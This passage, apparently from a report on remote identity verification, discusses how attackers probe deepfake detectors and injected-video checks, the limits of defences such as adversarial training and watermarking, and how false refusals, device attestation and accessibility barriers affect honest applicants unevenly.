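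An attacker who sees the detector's scores can also improve a fake step by step, as with the face-comparison services. Hiding the scores or adding noise has the same limits here. Even an error message such as "Virtual camera detected" can help the attacker, because it reveals which check to work on next. A vaguer message avoids this, but an honest applicant then doesn't learn that their background-blurring program caused the refusal.

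If the detector runs inside the app, every attacker receives a copy and can try to extract the model. Running it on a server keeps the model hidden, and ISO/IEC prefers server-side analysis of challenges. But if a company licenses the same detector to many banks, an attacker can practise on the bank with the weakest limits before moving to the others.

Adversarial training protects a detector against the kinds of altered fakes it was trained on. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, detectors trained this way remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack and take longer to train.

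An injected video succeeds only if the detector, the image quality check and the matcher all accept it, so the set of successful inputs is no larger than the smallest set accepted by any one of them. A genuine recording of the victim can pass all three. It contains no signs of synthesis for the detector to find, so a service also needs fresh challenges or a comparison with earlier submissions.

A verifier could compare an image with a stored record instead of guessing what fakes look like. *Doctor Trigger* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for published photographs. A publisher hides a weak signal in each portrait before release, keeps a private record of it, and later checks whether a circulating copy still matches. The method doesn't suit a remote identity check, because there is no earlier release of an applicant's live video to compare it with. A trusted camera would have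 to add the signal during capture, and ordinary applicants don't have one.

### What the checks cost applicants

The recommended ceiling would allow a service to refuse 15% of honest applicants, three times the limit NIST recommends for biometric logins. A service can wrongly refuse many applicants even if every check has a low error rate. If five checks each wrongly stop 2% of honest applicants, independently of one another, nearly 10% fail at least one.

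Applicants whose old phones have no certified key fail attestation every time. So do those who have replaced the phone's operating system, whether for privacy or to keep using the phone after the manufacturer stopped updating it. Trying again doesn't help these applicants the way it helps someone who was sitting in a dark room.

Requiring an app also excludes anyone who has only a computer. If the service also accepts browsers, attackers will use those instead, and the app's attestation will protect much less. The service could restrict accounts opened in a browser until the applicant completes a further check, such as a visit to a branch.

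A challenge with four actions of three seconds each adds 12 seconds to the session, and more if the applicant has to repeat one. Some people can't turn their head, and others can't see or hear the instructions. A passive light challenge requires no action from the applicant, but flashing colours can be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy. NIST's volume provides for trusted referees to help applicants who can't complete the normal process. This route has to be as secure as the normal one, because an attacker can ask for it too.

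The overall refusal rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one group is much higher. Suppose 30 of the 300 test transactions come from people with darker skin, and the product refuses 9 of them, along with 21 of the other 270. The overall rate is 10%, well below the ceiling, but the rate is 30% for people with darker skin and about 8% for everyone else. ISO/IEC requires a representative set of volunteers and results for each volunteer, but the ceiling applies only to the overall rate.

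Thirty transactions are also too few to measure a group's refusal rate. If the product refuses 3 of the 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. To know whether a product treats groups equally, an operator needs several hundred transactions from each group, on the kinds of phone its members use.
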